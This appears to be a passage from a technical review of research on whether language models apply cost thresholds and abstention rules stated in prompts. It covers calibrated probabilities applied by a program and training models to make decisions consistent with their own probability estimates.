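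*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested calibration in a similar setting. The main experiments used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a threshold t and a matching scoring rule, in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model is applying the threshold.

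For comparison, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, calibrated the probability of "yes" with isotonic regression, and used a program to apply the threshold to the result. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, as expected if the threshold was affecting the decisions. At 0.5, this method scored 0.067 points per question more than the models did with the abstention line. There was no clear difference at 0.75, and the gain at 0.9 was only 0.006.

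This result depended on calibration. At a threshold of 0.75, the uncalibrated probabilities gave a score of 0.65, below the 0.75 for always abstaining. The result also depended on fitting the calibration on questions similar to those it was applied to. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with different kinds of questions, the program again scored below always abstaining at this threshold.

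In other experiments, models have responded at least partly to thresholds in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its confidence was lower. The results may differ from those for triage partly because a triage model gives an ordinary answer whether or not it sends the patient to hospital, while a model that abstains withholds an answer it has already found. In Moon's tests, two larger models used the threshold when the prompt told them how likely an answer was to be right, but hardly used it when deciding whether to give their own answers.

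Putting the costs in the prompt makes most sense when a person acts directly on the model's advice, as with a consumer health service, and no program applies a threshold. The developer can do this without labelled cases, but needs some to check whether the resulting decisions are good. A program that already receives a probability can apply the threshold itself, without depending on whether the model follows instructions.

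### Training models to act on their probabilities

Smaller models can learn to follow stated costs more reliably. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters on yes/no decisions from 20 areas, including finance, medicine and education. One case describes a student who has failed every course. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should recommend support if the probability of dropping out is above 9%.

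The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then presented the same case with five cost ratios and eight ways of describing the decision, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. The training examples combined the model's own average probability with the decision that followed from it.

Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also changed the probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Training reduced both problems. When three of the larger models were trained to write out the calculation, fewer than 2% of their decisions on familiar kinds of description contradicted the probabilities they gave.

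Models did worse on unfamiliar descriptions. When training left out an entire class of descriptions, models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions involving that class. A program that reads the stated probability and applies the threshold in code avoids these contradictions.

Unlike a threshold formula, the trained models could notice when the prompt left out a cost. Before training, models that answered without reasoning were right about which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six were right at least 93% of the time. A program could use such a model to check that a case includes every cost before computing its threshold.

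This training does not make the probabilities more accurate, because the target is the model's own earlier estimate rather than the actual outcome. If a model estimates that 20% of students like this one will drop out when the true share is 5%, it learns to recommend support consistently, even though that recommendation is wrong. The company still needs labelled cases to find and correct that error.

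When Moon tried training OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model behaved less consistently. It answered 17% of the questions at a new threshold of 0.3, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%.
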